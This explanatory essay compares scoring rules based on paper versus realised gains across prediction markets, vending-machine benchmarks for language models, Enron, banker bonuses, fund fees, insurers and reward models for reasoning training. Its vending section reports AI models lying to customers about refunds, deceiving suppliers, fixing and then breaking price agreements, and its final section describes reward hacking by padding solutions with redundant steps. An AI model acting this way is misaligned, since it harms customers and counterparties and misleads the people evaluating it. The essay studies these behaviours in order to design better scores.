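Prediction-market contracts pay according to whether an event happens, so their holders cannot gain by pushing a closing price, but someone still has to decide whether the event happened. In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. People traded about $7 million on it, and it paid out as "Yes" although the two governments had not concluded an agreement.

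Polymarket left disputed outcomes like this one to the owners of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who had one vote for each token they committed. Critics traced about a quarter of the votes to a single owner with several accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome contradicted its clarification of the rules but did not refund the losing side. The voting records do not prove that the large owner had money on "Yes". But the rules allowed people to vote on contracts they owned, so the system relied on voters to ignore their own positions.

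A trader with 1 million "Yes" contracts receives $1 million if the vote is "Yes" and nothing if it is "No". Suppose the trader could swing the vote by buying $4 million of tokens, and the tokens lost 10% of their value before the trader resold them. Swinging the vote would cost $400,000 and leave a profit of $600,000, before subtracting the price of the contracts. UMA takes tokens from voters in the minority, which is meant to punish careless or dishonest votes. But if voters expect a large token holder to win, the penalty gives them a reason to vote the same way.

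End settlement does nothing to correct such a result, because a score calculated from settled cash will include the error in full.

### Comparing the defences

Valuing a holding at what its sale would bring is a good defence against the paper profit from a purchase. It does less against marking the close if the calculation starts from the latest price, because the adjustment then takes a fraction off a price that is already too high. Suppose an agent has shares marked at 1,000,000, and selling all of them would lower the price by 10%. Under the square-root formula, buying one-hundredth as many shares raises the price by 1%. After subtracting the cost of that purchase, the agent's wealth rises by about 10,000 at the marked price and by about 8,350 with the impact adjustment.

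A scorer can avoid this by valuing the holding at other traders' current bids. Similarly, *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* calculates liquidation wealth from quotes at which the agent could trade. The scorer can then work out how much of the holding those bids would absorb. The agent could try to deceive the scorer by placing bids from another account and cancelling them afterwards, so the scorer has to know who placed each bid.

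Averaging the price over a period makes the close more expensive to manipulate. Suppose the contracts in the earlier example pay the average of ten prices, and the price returns to 10 after each one. The agent's best plan is to buy 10 units before each price is recorded. This raises the average by 0.10, adds 10 to the payout on its 100 contracts and costs 5, so the profit falls from 50 to 5. In general, averaging n prices divides the highest possible profit by n. If the contracts instead pay one of the ten prices, picked at random afterwards, the agent's expected profit is the same but its score is noisier.

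The calculation depends on the price falling back quickly after a purchase. If one purchase keeps the price up for the whole period, the average rises as much as the final price would have, and the agent pays for the push only once. A longer period gives the price more time to fall back, but it also makes the score less accurate when real news moves the price. If the price is 10 for nine of ten observations and then drops to 8 on real news, the average is 9.80.

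Mango also averaged prices, but across three exchanges instead of over time. In the same simple model, averaging across three equally deep markets cuts the highest possible profit to a third. That is little protection when a trader can build a position of over 400 million contracts, because the profit grows with the square of the position.

In a simulation, the designer can use recorded prices or payouts that depend on an event outside the market, neither of which the agent can move. But recorded prices also hide the cost of trading. An agent that can buy and sell any quantity at 10 will never learn that buying 100 units would have raised the price to 11, so a policy that looks profitable in training may lose money in a real market. To account for this cost, the designer can charge the agent for the estimated price impact of each trade while still valuing its holdings at the recorded prices.

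Excluding an agent's own trades from the price used to value its holdings is a weaker version of the same idea. It stops the agent from setting the closing price with one last purchase. It doesn't help if other traders see the purchase and raise their bids, or if a second agent makes the purchase as a favour.

When an event or unusual asset has no reliable price, a person or an organisation has to decide how contracts on it settle. The decision is safer if the people making it have no position in the outcome, apply criteria written before trading began and have to publish their reasons. They can still make honest mistakes, and a bribe becomes more tempting as the amount at stake rises. A decision by thousands of token owners is not independent if some of them own the contracts being settled.

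Limits on position size reduce the incentive to manipulate under any of these arrangements. If an agent may own only half as many contracts, the most it can profit from pushing the closing price falls to a quarter of what it was. For a disputed event, the same limit halves the payout but leaves the cost of swinging the vote unchanged, so the profit in the voting example would fall from $600,000 to $100,000. The limit has to cover every account the agent controls, which Mango could not have enforced because it let people open accounts without identifying themselves.

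## Simulated vending businesses scored on net worth, then on bank balance

Unsold drinks have no closing price for their owner to push up. A benchmark can value them at their purchase price, which hides the loss on drinks nobody will buy, or leave them out and count only money. Of three benchmarks in which language models run vending machines, Vending-Bench (February 2025) and AutoVend (October 2026) value unsold stock at its purchase price, while Vending-Bench 2 (November 2025) counts only the bank balance.

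### Three scores for the same delivery

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave each model $500 and one simulated machine with a fee of $2 a day. The model emails suppliers, orders goods and sets prices. A second program follows its instructions to stock the machine and collect the takings. At the end of the run, the score is

net worth = cash in hand + cash still in the machine + unsold stock at its wholesale price

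A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and stops early if the model can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The number of simulated days therefore depends on how the model uses its tools.

Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and scores the model on its bank balance at the end. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the new version averages this balance over five runs. The new version also adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The model's instructions reveal the scoring rule by telling it to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after one year.

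Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, put one model in charge of 20 machines and a shared warehouse for 180 days, with 40,000 yuan to start. They went back to counting stock:

net assets = cash + (unexpired units of each product × that product's unit cost)

The count includes units on shelves, in the warehouse and on their way from the supplier, but not expired units. The instructions state this rule and add that buying stock is "not by itself a gain or a loss".

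Suppose an agent has $1,000 in cash and no stock. On the last day it pays $400 for goods that reach its storage that evening, too late to sell. The table shows how much the purchase changes each score, first for goods that nobody would buy and then for goods that another operator would buy for $300.

| Stock bought for $400 | Vending-Bench | Vending-Bench 2 | AutoVend | End settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
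| Worthless | 0 | −400 | 0 | −400 |
| Would fetch $300 | 0 | −400 | 0 | −100 |

The bank balance is correct for the worthless goods but $300 too low for the others. Valuing stock at cost is too high for both, by $400 and $100 respectively. Accountants usually correct this by valuing stock at the lower of its cost and what it would fetch, which would give −$400 for the worthless goods and −$100 for the others.

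Backlund and Petersson's rule covers products in storage or in the machine, so an order still on its way when the run ends appears to add nothing to the score, whereas AutoVend counts it in full. AutoVend's deliveries normally take three days, so in the last three days an agent can spend any amount on goods it has no chance of selling without changing its score. It can even spend money it doesn't have, because its cash may go below zero and it owes no interest.

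### Unsold stock in the best run

Valuing stock at cost doesn't create paper gains but, like the sale-by-sale reward, it leaves losses on unsold goods out of the score. AutoVend writes off goods when they expire, 30 or 90 days after they reach the warehouse, but the episode ends before goods bought late can expire.

This also gives the agent a reason to refuse a sensible clearance sale. AutoVend allows prices as low as half the suggested price and assumes gross margins of 30–40% on drinks. If a drink has a suggested price of 10 yuan and a cost of 6.50, an owner closing the business would accept 5 yuan for the last bottle on the final day. But that sale would reduce the agent's net assets by 1.50, while keeping the bottle would leave them unchanged.

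The first Vending-Bench results show how much the scoring rule can matter. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average net worth of $2,217.93, followed by o3-mini with $906.86, while a person who did the task once reached $844.05. Net worth rose in seven of the two leading models' ten runs, but only one run finished with more cash in hand than the original $500.

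In the run with the highest net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept adding to its storage. When the machine ran low, the model ordered new products instead of using the ones it already had. Backlund and Petersson call this "some degree of mismanagement", which fits better than gaming does. Buying extra stock valued at cost neither raises nor lowers net worth, so the score didn't reward or penalise the mistake.

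Models also tended to stop trading before a run ended. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its last sale 82% of the way through, and o3-mini at 80%. Their remaining stock still counted at its full purchase price, even though they were no longer selling it.

AutoVend produced a similar case 20 months later. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. Some of those products had no recorded sales in that period. The warehouse already held 2,158 unexpired units of one of them when the model ordered another 80. If the 80 units arrived on time, their rent would have lowered the score by about 22 yuan by day 180, whatever the model paid for them. If each unit cost 3 yuan and none expired before the end, all 2,238 units would have added about 6,700 yuan to net assets, or 7% of Kimi K3's average result. Shi and colleagues describe the case as poor planning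 for inventory costs and do not claim that it was common.

| AutoVend, average of three runs | Final net assets, thousand yuan |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.35 |
| Simple rule-based program | 210.97 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.43 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.52 |

(The figure for the rule-based program comes from one run.)

Shi and colleagues don't split net assets into cash and stock, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of the stock held by two of the models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned a daily gross profit equal to 5.89% of the stock it held, and that profit had to cover at least the rise in its net assets and the fixed fee of 80 yuan a day. It must therefore have held at least about 7,300 yuan of stock on an average day. The same calculation for GLM-5.3-Flash gives a minimum of about 18,900 yuan. These amounts are 7% and 13% of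 the two models' final net assets, too little to put GPT-6.1 Sol's lead in doubt. A different valuation of stock could affect the ranking of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3, whose averages are 11,520 yuan apart.

### Why a cash score favours empty shelves

Under the bank-balance rule, unsold stock counts for nothing at the end, so the agent should stop ordering early enough to sell what it has. Suppose a drink costs $1.50 and sells for $2.15. Buying one more is worthwhile only if the chance of selling it in time is above 1.50 ÷ 2.15, or about 70%. If settlement at the end credited unsold drinks at a resale price of $1 each, the chance would only need to be above about 43%. If they were valued at cost, any chance above zero would justify the purchase, ignoring storage costs.

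An owner who planned to open the next morning would keep the machine stocked, but an agent scored on its final bank balance gains by running the stock down. The score therefore measures how well the agent winds up a business as well as how well it runs one. Over a year the distortion is probably small. An agent that normally carries $400 of stock can gain at most $400 this way, compared with the $11,182 that the best model averaged in July 2026. In a two-week benchmark, the last few days could decide the ranking.

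Epoch AI describes the change from net worth to bank balance only as streamlining the score into "a single headline metric" and does not mention gaming. The change could be read as a fix for the hoarding in the first benchmark, because Backlund and Petersson had already written that having all cash tied up in inventory was "generally not preferable in a business" and had tracked cash separately. Shi and colleagues returned to net assets, but they don't present this as a correction of the cash rule.

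There is also no good evidence that a model has exploited the last day under the cash rule. The closest evidence is in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post by Andon Labs, the company that runs the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 kept notes with names such as "endgame_plan" and often left its machine mostly empty, which would both fit an agent preparing to close its business. But Andon Labs lists the empty machine among the model's mistakes, and Claude Opus 4.7, which kept its machine stocked, finished with much more money. To test for a last-day effect, an evaluator could run the same model with and without a known end date and compare its orders in the final weeks.

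### Refunds, suppliers and price agreements

A bank balance doesn't show how the agent got the money. In 2026, Andon Labs documented several ways an agent can raise its balance at someone else's expense. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017.59 on Vending-Bench 2, against $5,478.16 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. While setting the record, Claude Opus 4.6 falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund, deceived suppliers about its purchase history and tried to coordinate prices with competitors.

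The gain from leaving refunds unpaid is partly an accounting error. Marked wealth subtracts debts, including money owed to customers, but none of the three vending scores subtracts unpaid refunds. Subtracting every refund still owed at the end would remove the gain from ignoring complaints. No such correction exists for a discount won by lying to a supplier, because the money saved stays in the account and looks the same as money saved by honest bargaining.

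Price agreements appear mostly in Vending-Bench Arena, a version where several models run competing machines and can email one another. Customers there almost always choose the cheapest option. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed to fix prices and then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Futurism describes an earlier agreement in which Claude Opus 4.6 brought the price of bottled water to $3 and steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers.

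Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models colluded equally often. In five Arena runs, however, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed an agreement. It also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which explains some but not all of the difference.

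In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote and reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because customers were part of the simulation.

In the Arena run that Andon Labs published in July 2026, the models also cheated each other. Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that all the competitors bought at $1.50, then charged $2.14 once the others agreed. Suppose customers buy 90 drinks a day. If three sellers share those sales equally at $2.15, each makes $19.50 a day. If one charges $2.14 and takes every sale, it makes $57.60, so a cash score strongly rewards breaking the agreement.

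TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 dropped its agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week. Opus 5 also made up better offers from rival suppliers and ignored complaints that called for refunds, though it didn't falsely promise to pay them.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives Opus 5's average final balance as $11,182, a record for the benchmark. That is less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 a year that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn.

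The scores don't measure how much money the misconduct made. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but it also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and paid honest ones about twice as much for goods. Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 but finished behind it in the Arena. GPT-5.5, which never accepted an offer to collude, beat them both.

These models may also treat real customers differently. The instruction to do whatever it takes invites hard bargaining, and several models wrote that they were in a simulation. According to an account of a talk by Petersson from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), evaluators therefore cannot tell whether a test shows how an agent would treat a real customer or how it acts when it believes nobody can be hurt. TechFeed notes that Anthropic's own tests found less deception in Opus 5 than in the company's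 other recent models.

Going back to net worth wouldn't discourage any of this, because a withheld refund or an inflated price adds just as much to net worth as to the bank balance. AutoVend discourages one harm, selling expired products, with a fine of 1,000 yuan per unit. That is far more than a snack or drink brings in, so the sale lowers the agent's score. The fine works because the simulator tracks every product's expiry date. To fine a model for inventing a rival quote, the scorer would have to read the model's emails and determine which claims were false.

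## Bonuses, fund fees and bank capital: people scored on paper or realised gains

Companies, banks and investment funds scored people by these rules long before anyone applied them to software. The evidence is messier than experimental evidence, because people change jobs, pay tax and go to court. But it covers decades, and many of those people helped decide how to measure their own results.

### How Enron booked a profit on a video contract

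In April 2000, the US energy company Enron agreed to stream films to customers of Blockbuster, a chain of video shops, although Enron's broadband division did not yet have the technology and Blockbuster lacked the rights to distribute new films over the internet. By late summer, the division expected to miss its earnings target for the year. The SEC's *First Amended Complaint*, from the US securities regulator's lawsuit against seven of the division's former managers, describes how two of them allegedly made up the shortfall.

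They estimated what the contract would earn over its life and moved it into a new joint venture. They then sold part of Enron's stake in the venture for cash equal to the present value of some of the expected receipts. The division immediately recorded the cash as earnings, $53 million in the last quarter of 2000 and $58 million in the first quarter of 2001. Enron and Blockbuster ended the contract on 9 March 2001, before that quarter ended. According to the Mail & Guardian, prosecutors said the venture had generated no revenue.

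Booking a contract this way makes profit depend on a forecast. If a contract is expected to bring in 10 a year for 20 years, its present value at 8% interest is about 98. A manager with a bonus of 5% of booked profit would collect 4.9 in the first year. By raising the forecast to 12 a year, the manager could add almost 20 to the profit and about 1 to the bonus before any customer had paid.

Enron's profit looked like a realised gain because it received $111 million in cash, but the buyer was an investment vehicle that a Canadian bank, CIBC, had set up and partly funded. The SEC alleges that Enron orally guaranteed the bank against losses and promised its joint-venture partner its money back plus a fixed profit. If a seller has to cover the buyer's losses, the sale works more like a loan. Suppose an agent buys a holding for 10, sells it for 15 and secretly promises to buy it back for 15. It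 has 5 more in cash than it started with, but it still bears the whole risk of a fall in the price. A scorer who counts only sales has to look for such promises, and the SEC alleges that the managers kept theirs out of the contracts because the auditors would have objected.

In October 2001, Enron announced a $180 million charge for restructuring its broadband division. The charge covered severance pay, losses on the sale of inventory and the reduced value of the business that included the video venture, so the total doesn't show how much of the $111 million Enron was reversing. The company filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

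These claims about the managers remain allegations. A jury convicted the division's finance chief, Kevin Howard, on five counts, but the trial judge set the convictions aside and ordered a new trial. An appeal court upheld that decision in *United States of America v. Kevin Howard* (Davis, 2008). Prosecutors had argued in part that Howard deprived Enron of his "honest services". After the trial, a ruling in another Enron case held that this charge does not apply when an employer deliberately ties an employee's interests to a company goal and the employee pursues the goal believing that both will benefit. An earnings target can be such a goal. Employees who game a target may therefore be doing what their employer rewarded them for, even when the resulting accounts are false.

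### Who was paid on Enron's results

The US Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation (2003) examined how Enron paid its executives. Bonuses depended on reported earnings. Staff who developed international projects could also hold interests in them, with awards of up to $7 million for a single project. But most of the money came from Enron's shares. In 2000, the 200 highest-paid employees received $1.42 billion, of which $1.06 billion came from stock options, $132 million from restricted stock and $57 million from bonuses. Enron reported net earnings of $979 million for that year, later revised to $842 million.

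A stock option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is 50 and the share rises to 80, the holder can use the option, sell the share and make 30. If the share falls to 1, the holder doesn't use the option and owes nothing. An option therefore has features of both the gains-only and the sale-by-sale reward, since the holder profits when the share rises, owes nothing when it falls, and chooses when to use the option.

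The SEC also accuses five of the division's executives of making about $155 million by selling Enron shares at inflated prices. That part of the case concerns false claims about the broadband network, but anyone who held shares while the company was booking doubtful profits could have done the same. Enron's shares fell from $82 in late January 2001 to less than $1 by the time of the bankruptcy. An executive who sold in January had a fully realised gain, even though much of what the buyers paid for never materialised.

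### Holding back bankers' bonuses

One remedy is to defer part of a bonus for years, so that the employer can cancel it if the profits turn out to be false or the risks reckless. With a clawback, the employer takes back money the employee has already received.

Enron's executives had deferred pay too, though mainly to postpone tax. The 200 highest-paid employees deferred more than $150 million between 1998 and 2001. They could withdraw the money early if they gave up 10% of it and a company committee agreed. As the company neared collapse, 211 people asked to do so. The Joint Committee on Taxation reports that about 127 of them received over $53 million between 30 October and 29 November 2001, within five weeks of the bankruptcy. The 10% penalty was worth paying for anyone who expected to lose more by waiting, and insiders are often the first to see such losses coming. Deferred pay can act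 as security against later losses only if its owner can't withdraw it when trouble appears.

UK banks must defer part of the bonuses of "material risk takers", staff whose decisions can put a bank at serious risk, although firms may exempt some of them. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* relaxed the rules in October 2025. Banks must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that over at least four years, and they can pay the deferred part in instalments from the first year. Previously, the minimum was seven years for some senior managers, and staff in some roles could receive no deferred pay before the third year.

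FStech's *Bank of England halves banker bonus deferral to four years* gives the old maximum as eight years. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* attributes the extra year to a retention period of 6 to 12 months that followed the seven years. The reform abolished this period for deferred awards. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the new rules became mandatory on 1 January 2026 for banks whose pay year is the calendar year. Banks could apply several of the changes earlier, even to unpaid awards from previous years.

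The table shows how much of a £1 million bonus a bank could still cancel under each set of rules. It assumes equal yearly instalments and applies the old rules in their strictest form, with 60% deferred and paid from the third to the seventh year.

| Time since the award | Still unpaid, old rules | Still unpaid, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the award | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 2½ years | £600,000 | £234,000 |
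| 3½ years | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4½ years | £360,000 | £0 |
| 6½ years | £120,000 | £0 |

The Prudential Regulation Authority based the four-year minimum partly on its own records of how long bad decisions took to come to light. In recent years, 70% of the bad outcomes surfaced within four years, but fewer than half within three. This contradicts the argument it had received for a three-year minimum, that most problems emerge within three years. The figures also show a weakness in the four-year minimum. More than half of the problems surfaced after the third year, when a bank paying in equal instalments has at most one left to cancel, which in the table is £117,000 out of £1 million. The true position is slightly better, because bonuses usually follow some months after the decisions they reward.

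Supporters of the change argue that long deferral makes UK banks less attractive employers than their foreign rivals. Sam Woods, who heads the Prudential Regulation Authority, said that the reform would remove red tape without bringing back the kind of pay that contributed to the 2008 crisis. Less onerous deferral could also make banks safer, because they may pay more in bonuses and less in fixed salary, which leaves more pay that they can cut after a bad year. The authority concedes that shorter periods make it more likely that a loss will emerge after the bank has paid out. It expects banks to freeze awards during investigations, and notes that they can cut later bonuses for earlier misconduct. Neither measure recovers money from someone who left with everything paid before the problem surfaced, so the bank needs a clawback for those cases.

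Records of when losses surface can't show whether deferral makes bankers take fewer risks. The financial incentive to do so looks modest. Suppose a risky trade adds £100,000 to a bonus that is already above £660,000, and has a 20% chance of causing a loss that surfaces after three and a half years. If the loss surfaced, the banker would forfeit £15,000 under the new rules, so the expected penalty is £3,000. Under the old rules in the table, the expected penalty would have been £9,600. A banker who cared only about this money would make the trade under either set of rules. Fear of dismissal or of a clawback may matter more than the deferred pay.

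It is hard to tell whether deferring bonuses reduces risk-taking, because regulators introduced deferral alongside higher capital requirements and personal accountability for senior managers, and any of the three could explain a fall. The old rules created one useful comparison, since a banker just above the £500,000 threshold had 60% of the bonus deferred while a colleague just below could have 40%. Even that comparison is imperfect, because banks set the size of each bonus and could have kept favoured staff below the threshold. The new rules remove the jump by applying the higher rate only to the part of the bonus above the threshold.

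### A share of each deal or of the whole fund

Private equity funds buy companies and sell them some years later. Their managers usually receive a share of the profit, often 20%. Investors and managers have to agree whether to calculate that share on each sale or on the fund as a whole.

Suppose a fund makes two investments of 100 each, then sells the first for 200 and the second for 0, so it breaks even. If the managers take 20% of the gain on each profitable deal, they receive 20 from the first sale, and the investors get back only 180 of their 200. Under whole-fund settlement, the managers receive nothing until the investors have their 200 back, so the full 200 from the first sale goes to the investors and nothing is left for the managers.

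| Sale prices | Fund's gain | Managers' share, deal by deal | Managers' share, whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | +200 | 40 | 40 |
| 200 and 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | −200 | 0 | 0 |

Many deal-by-deal contracts deduct losses the fund has already realised. If the second investment had failed first, the managers would have had to make up that loss before taking a share of the gain. This gives them a reason to sell the winners early and put off selling the losers. Some contracts also deduct falls in the value of unsold investments, but the managers often estimate those values themselves.

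Whole-fund settlement still rewards managers for taking risks. If each of two investments independently has an even chance of fetching 200 or 0, the fund's average gain is zero, but the managers' expected share is 20 when settled deal by deal and 10 when settled over the whole fund. Their expected share is positive because they take part of a gain and bear none of a loss, as under the gains-only reward. With ten such investments, it is 100 deal by deal and about 25 for the whole fund, since gains and losses increasingly offset each other. Managers can avoid that offset by choosing investments that succeed or fail together. With two investments linked in this way, their expected share for the whole fund rises from 10 to 20.

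A deal-by-deal contract gives the same result only if a clawback recovers the 20 after the second investment fails. By then the firm may have passed the money on to its partners, who may have spent it or paid tax on it. Contracts often limit repayment to what was left after tax, so if the tax rate was 30%, the investors can recover at most 14. If two partners each received half and are liable only for their own share, and one is bankrupt, the investors recover 7. Investors may also hesitate to sue a firm whose next fund they want to join.

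Delay costs the investors money even when the managers repay everything. If the managers received the 20 in year three and return it in year ten, seven years of interest at 5% would have turned it into about 28, so they still gain about 8. The investors avoid most of these problems if the 20 goes into a separate account until the fund has sold everything. Nobody then has to recover it, although the managers wait longer for pay they may well have earned.

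### Investors who sell their winners

People also score themselves. Odean (1998), in *Are investors reluctant to realize their losses?*, examined 10,000 accounts at a US discount broker for the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning shares too soon and hold losing ones too long.

Counting sales alone would be misleading. An investor who holds eight winners and two losers, and sells two winners and one loser, has sold more winners than losers, but only a quarter of the winners and half of the losers. Odean therefore also counted the shares that investors kept, using records from 1987 to 1993. Ignatius (1999) explains the method in a summary under the same title. For each day, an unsold share counted as a paper gain if even the day's lowest price was above the average purchase price, and as a paper loss if even the highest was below it.

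Investors sold winners at a much higher rate than losers in every month but December, when many sold losers to reduce their tax. Neither rebalancing portfolios nor avoiding the higher trading costs of low-priced shares explained this preference. If investors kept losers because they expected them to recover, later prices did not justify that belief. The habit lowered their returns, particularly in taxable accounts.

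Nicholas Barberis and Wei Xiong proposed an explanation that closely resembles the sale-by-sale reward. In their model of "realisation utility", investors feel pleasure when they sell at a gain and pain when they sell at a loss, and care less about feelings further in the future. They sell losing investments only when an outside need for cash forces them to.

In a simplified version of Barberis and Xiong's model, an investor buys a share for 100 that is equally likely to rise or fall by 10 and then stays at its new price. The investor sells a winner at once and collects +10, but keeps a loser until they need the cash, which has a 10% chance of happening each year. With a yearly discount factor of 0.92, the loss counts on average for about 53% of its size. The purchase therefore scores ½ × 10 − ½ × 5.3, or about +2.3, although its average profit is zero. If the price moves by 40 instead, the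 score is +9.3. The investor would even accept a share that is equally likely to gain 28 or lose 52, which loses 12 on average. The full model also predicts that investors will favour volatile shares.

The model explains the behaviour but doesn't prove that feelings cause it. Sadighian's trading programs had no feelings about their purchases, and they also held on to losing positions.

Realised results can also mislead investors about their own skill. In an experiment by Gödker, Jin and Odean (2021), participants judged their investing ability by their realised gains and losses, and gave too little weight to their whole portfolio's performance. An investor who sells three winners and keeps three losers of the same size has made no money overall but remembers three successes. In their theoretical model, this bias can lead to overconfidence, too much trading and worse results.

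Barber, Lee and colleagues (2007) found that 84% of investors on the Taiwan Stock Exchange sold winners faster than losers. Individuals, companies and dealers were reluctant to realise losses, but mutual funds and foreign investors were not. One possible reason is that a mutual fund publishes its value at market prices, so selling a loser doesn't make its results look worse. Professional training could explain the difference equally well. The quarter-end jumps in US fund returns also suggest that reporting at market prices tempts managers to push those prices up.

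### Insurers that sold good bonds to look stronger

For banks and insurers, the accounts also determine whether a regulator steps in. In the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, rating agencies sharply downgraded thousands of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans such as mortgages. Whether US insurers sold these bonds depended on how they valued them.

A US insurer's main safety measure is its capital divided by the capital that regulators require for its risks. This ratio has to stay above 2. Riskier bonds require more capital, up to 1.4% of their value for investment-grade bonds and 10% for bonds rated CCC, a very low rating.

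Suppose an insurer has capital of 60 and required capital of 10. It holds asset-backed bonds that cost 100. They are downgraded from the lowest investment grade to CCC, and their price drops to 60. The insurer also owns government bonds with a paper gain of 10. The table assumes that cash and government bonds require no capital, and leaves out tax.

| What the insurer does after the downgrade | Capital | Required capital | Ratio |
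|---|---|---|---|
| Values the bonds at market price and keeps them | 20 | 14.6 | 1.4 |
| Values the bonds at market price and sells them | 20 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Values the bonds at cost and keeps them | 60 | 18.6 | 3.2 |
| Values the bonds at cost and sells them | 20 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Values the bonds at cost, keeps them and sells the government bonds | 70 | 18.6 | 3.8 |

An insurer that values its bonds at market prices has already recorded the loss on the bad ones, so selling them improves its ratio. An insurer that values them at cost would record the loss only by selling, so it looks better if it keeps them. It looks better still if it sells its good government bonds, a practice called gains trading, although the sale makes it no richer.

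*Is Historical Cost Accounting a Panacea?* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and colleagues, 2015) tests for gains trading using the holdings and trades of 1,882 US insurers from 2004 to 2010. Property and casualty insurers had to value bonds that fell below investment grade at the lower of cost or market price, while life insurers could largely keep them at cost. As the table predicts, property and casualty insurers were significantly more likely to sell downgraded bonds. Gains trading was significantly more common among life insurers. Insurers hit hardest by the downgrades tended to sell unrelated government and corporate bonds with the largest paper gains, and those with the weakest capital ratios did so most.

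Life insurers differ from property insurers in many other ways, such as how long they expect to hold investments, so Ellul and colleagues also compared life insurers with one another. Some US states pushed them harder than others to recognise market losses. Life insurers in the stricter states sold more of the downgraded bonds and did less gains trading, which makes it more likely that the accounting rule was responsible.

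The argument for valuing assets at cost is that market prices can be far too low in a crisis. If every institution has to record those prices, many may have to sell at once and push prices down further. Ellul and colleagues cite a September 2008 letter in which the American Bankers Association told the US securities regulator that accounting at market values had made the crisis worse. But valuing bonds at cost did not prevent all such damage. Corporate bonds on which life insurers had large paper gains did worse during the crisis than similar bonds, which suggests that gains trading pushed their prices down. Losses on mortgage bonds thus spread to the bonds of sound companies, because selling those bonds let insurers record gains.

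### Silicon Valley Bank and the choice of when to sell

Scoring realised gains works only when the agent can't choose what to realise or when. Suppose a manager holds one investment that is up 50 and another that is down 50, and must sell one of them this year. If the manager chooses, the score is +50. If the scorer picks one at random, the average score is 0, which is correct, though any single score will be +50 or -50. If the manager must sell both together but can choose the year, the loss counts along with the gain, but the manager can still delay realising an overall loss until after collecting several bonuses or changing jobs.

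US accounting rules partly restrict these choices for banks. A bank can value a bond at cost if it commits to holding the bond until repayment. If it then sells some of these bonds, it normally has to stop valuing the rest at cost. This discourages the bank from selling only the bonds that have risen in value, but losses stay out of the accounts for as long as the bank can avoid selling.

Silicon Valley Bank had bought large amounts of long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rise, such bonds lose value because newer ones pay more. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth only about 76% of its face value once new bonds pay 4.5%. The loss is real even though the owner will get the full face value back after ten years. For every 100 invested, the owner receives 3 less each year than a new bond would pay, and those missing payments are worth about 24 today.

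At the end of 2022, the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank had committed to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, and its equity was about $16 billion. The bank disclosed the gap in its annual report but did not subtract it from its equity. The Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure found that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and returns on equity, with no measure of risk. They had little to gain from selling the bonds early and recording the loss.

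As customers withdrew money, the bank needed cash and could no longer choose when to sell. On 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold about $21 billion of other bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were expected to request about another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank.

Valuing the bonds at cost would have done less harm if the depositors had stayed, because the bank could then have waited for repayment and taken the loss slowly as low interest income. But depositors could withdraw their money at any time. If the bank had subtracted the losses as they arose, its equity would have shrunk visibly during 2022, when it had more time to raise money, though this might also have frightened depositors into leaving months earlier.

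## Step scores and final-answer scores in training language models to reason

Developers train language models to reason by having them write solutions in steps, for example to mathematics problems, and rewarding the good ones. Checking only the final answer works like settlement at the end of an episode. If developers also score each step, that score works like the mark on an unsold bond, because it estimates how a solution will turn out before it is finished.

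Step scores usually come from a process reward model, a second model that judges whether each step is correct. To train one for *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write eight continuations from each step of sample solutions. They labelled a step correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. The resulting score is close to a forecast of whether the right answer can be reached from that step, like the price of a contract that will pay 0 or 1.

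### Repeating steps to raise the score

A redundant but correct step leaves a solution about as promising as before, so it can earn a high score. If training adds up the step scores, ten redundant steps at 0.8 each add 8 to the total reward. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, a correct final answer added only 5, so a model could earn more by padding a wrong solution than by solving the problem. Marklund and colleagues studied this error, in which an agent receives a reward for every step it spends in a promising state.

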